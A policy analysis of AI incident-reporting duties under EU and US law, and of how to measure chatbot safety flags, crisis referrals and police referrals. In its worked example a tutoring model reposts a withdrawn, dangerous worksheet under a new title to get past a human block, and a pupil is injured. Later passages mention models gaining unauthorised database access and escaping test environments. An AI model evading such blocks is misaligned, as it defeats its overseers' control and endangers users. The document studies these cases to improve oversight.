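On Tuesday, a pupil in Dublin tries the experiment at home and ends up in hospital with serious lung damage. The school tells the tutoring company on Wednesday, and the company sends the request ID to the provider. By Thursday, the provider has found that all 14 pupils were working from the same worksheet, which the tutor had written. At nine on Friday morning, its investigators discover that the tutoring company's staff had withdrawn the worksheet a week earlier, and that the model had posted it again under a new title to get past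 the block.

| Duty | Who reports | When the clock starts | Report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | The tutoring company | Tuesday 11 January, when the school learns of the injury | 26 January |
| Article 55 and the Code | The model provider | Thursday 13 January, when it connects its model to the injury | 28 January |
| SB 53 | The model provider | Friday 14 January, when it finds that the model got around the block | 29 January |
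| RAISE Act | The model provider | Friday 14 January at 9 a.m. | Monday 17 January at 9 a.m. |

The Article 73 deadline may run from when either the provider or the deployer became aware of the incident. Here the deployer is the school, so the reporting period could start before the tutoring company knows anything. If the school waits two weeks to tell the company, the company could have only a day left to report. If the pupil died, the Article 73 deadline would move to 21 January and the Code's to 23 January.

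Whether the two American duties apply depends on what the investigators found on Friday. If the tutor had only written a dangerous worksheet, one injured pupil would be far below the threshold of 50 people, and the provider would not have to report to California or New York. But the tutor also reposted the worksheet against instructions, which arguably amounts to a loss of control that caused bodily injury, and that is reportable even with a single victim. A lawyer could argue that the reposting was an ordinary software fault. The provider has 72 hours to decide, over a weekend that ends in a US public holiday, so it would be wise to report the incident without waiting to settle that question.

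If the worksheet might still be on other class pages, more pupils could be about to get hurt. The provider should then treat the 24-hour rule as applying and alert a suitable authority by Saturday morning. It should also contact the schools at once, since they can stop the experiment faster than any regulator.

The tutoring company has to save a copy of the faulty version and its logs before it repairs the tutor. Under Article 73, a provider investigating an incident must tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. The company can still take the worksheet down or switch the tutor off.

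The useful facts for a regulator are the worksheet, the times, the withdrawn page and the reviewers' 14 dismissals. It doesn't need the names of the 14 pupils, and their codes would add little. A provider should also run software that groups similar flags across customers, because a reviewer who saw all 14 flags together on Monday would have asked where the experiment came from, a day before the pupil tried it.

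### Counting crisis referrals

From 1 July 2027, California's SB 243 will require companies that run companion chatbots to report once a year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Baker McKenzie says the report must describe the company's suicide-prevention protocols and state how many times it referred users to a crisis service. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says the reports may not contain personal information about users, and the office must post data from them on its website. AB 1988, the bill that would pause some conversations after a second crisis message, would also require an annual report on those pauses from 2028.

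"Referral" here means showing someone a helpline, not reporting them to the police, so a large number isn't alarming by itself. It isn't reassuring either. Take two chatbots with a million conversations each, 1 percent of which contain suicidal content, as in the audit of the mental-health app Ash:

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with suicidal content | 10,000 | 10,000 |
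| Share of them it catches | 100% | 50% |
| Share of other conversations it flags by mistake | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| Correct referrals | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Mistaken referrals | 7,920 | 12,870 |
| Total it reports to California | 17,920 | 17,870 |

The totals are nearly identical, but Chatbot B never shows a helpline to half of the people who need one. A bad system can even look better than a good one, because a company can raise its total by showing the helpline to everyone who mentions being tired.

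Hanson points out that chatbots tend to miss indirect signs of suicidal thinking, so even honest companies will struggle to report accurate figures. Hanson also warns that too many false reports could overwhelm the reporting systems. That danger is smaller if each company reports one number a year instead of individual cases, but a number inflated by mistakes could still lead officials to spend money in the wrong place.

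California could make the count much more informative by asking each company to have clinicians read a random sample of conversations, including ones the system did not flag. A few hundred conversations, as in the Ash audit, would be enough for a rough estimate.

### OpenAI's Community Safety Report

OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026, so it should include the quarter in which OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the police. Rijo reports that it will explain how OpenAI trains its systems to detect and respond to violence and other safety problems, and will include anonymised examples, policy changes and "relevant data".

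OpenAI hasn't said what that data will include. It hasn't committed to publishing referrals by country, account bans, the number of chats that ChatGPT ends automatically, or the error rate of the system that guesses users' ages. Examples are useful because, unlike totals, they show how reviewers think. But OpenAI will choose the examples, and it is unlikely to pick the most embarrassing ones.

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires counts of moderation decisions, so much of the counting is done. It is harder to connect these counts so that a reader can follow flags from the classifier to their outcome.

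### Figures that would let an outsider judge the system

An outsider needs six numbers covering the same period and the same kind of risk. The table uses the earlier worked example of 10 million conversations and adds invented figures for what happened after the review.

| Figure | Example | What an outsider can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 10,095 | How often the system reacts, here once in about 1,000 conversations |
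| Reviews | 10,095 read, 186 upheld | How often a person agrees with the classifier, here 1.8% |
| Actions | 186 accounts suspended | What happens to users after a flag is upheld |
| Reversals | 60 appeals, 30 successful | The least number of mistakes the reviewers made |
| Referrals | 50 users reported to the police | How often the company takes the most serious step |
| Outcomes | 20 real dangers, 25 false alarms, 5 unknown | How often that step was justified, here in 44% of the known cases |

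Any of these is easy to misread alone. If referrals doubled to 100, users might have become more dangerous, or OpenAI might have loosened its criteria, as it did after Tumbler Ridge. If the number of real dangers among them also doubled, from 20 to 40, the extra referrals were probably worthwhile. If it rose only to 22, the company sent the police to dozens more people and found just two more real dangers.

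Outcomes are the hardest data to collect because only the police have them, and they may not want to discuss an open case. A company can still ask them to return a code for each referral, such as "danger confirmed", "no danger found" or "could not identify the person". It should also publish the number of unanswered requests, so that nobody assumes those referrals were successful.

The six figures leave out dangerous conversations that nobody flagged. Random checks of unflagged conversations work for suicidal content, which is fairly common, but planned violence is too rare for them. In the worked example, the classifier misses 5 dangerous conversations among almost 10 million, so reviewers would have to read about 2 million unflagged ones to expect to find one. A company would learn more by reading conversations that scored just below the threshold, and by checking how its system had classified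 the conversations of people who later committed an attack.

Breakdowns by language, country and type of risk would help too, but very small numbers can make people identifiable. A count of one referral in Iceland, for example, may be enough for neighbours to work out whom the police visited. Companies should therefore merge any group of fewer than about ten cases into a larger one.

### Individual reports or totals

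A regulator that receives only totals can miss the failures it exists to find. The totals for the worksheet case would look excellent, because the provider reviewed all 14 flags within a day and punished no innocent pupil. Only an account of the case itself would show that the reviewers never saw the connection and that the model had put a withdrawn page back online.

Sending regulators every flag would be worse. By the earlier estimate, a large chatbot could produce tens of millions of flags a year. The agency would hold far more private conversations than it had time to read, and hackers, other officials or a future government might misuse them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) treats how to triage incident information as one of the main choices California faces in carrying out SB 53, even though the state will receive only a tiny fraction as many reports.

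The current American thresholds err in the other direction, by requiring too little. Singer and colleagues note that models have already gained unauthorised access to outside databases. SB 53 doesn't require a report of such a break-in unless someone was hurt, or the model also deceived its developer and made a catastrophe materially more likely. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses elsewhere. It recommends wider incident reporting, mandatory independent oversight and a power to order emergency shutdowns. These proposals are not yet law. In *Pacing our model development*, OpenAI itself asks California to require monitoring for serious incidents while models are still in training and evaluation.

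Those proposals mostly concern what models do on their own, so they would not obviously cover a company that flags a dangerous user and then makes the wrong decision. California and New York could cover such cases by requiring a report whenever a company learns that a user it had flagged for violence or self-harm has since killed or seriously injured someone, or has died by suicide. The duty should be limited to cases the company learns about, since it usually doesn't know what happened to a user. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to explain its Tumbler Ridge decision to a regulator within days of learning the shooter's name, instead of leaving the families to seek the facts in court.

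An incident report to a regulator needs the dates of the flags, what the reviewers decided and why, and which rule they applied. It doesn't need the user's name or the full conversation. If the regulator doubts the company's account, it could send an independent inspector to read the original text on the company's premises. California recently passed SB 813, which sets up a framework for outside organisations to assess AI systems for safety, and these organisations could do the inspections. They could also read a random sample of the flags that reviewers dismissed, to check the company's totals without removing any conversations from the premises.
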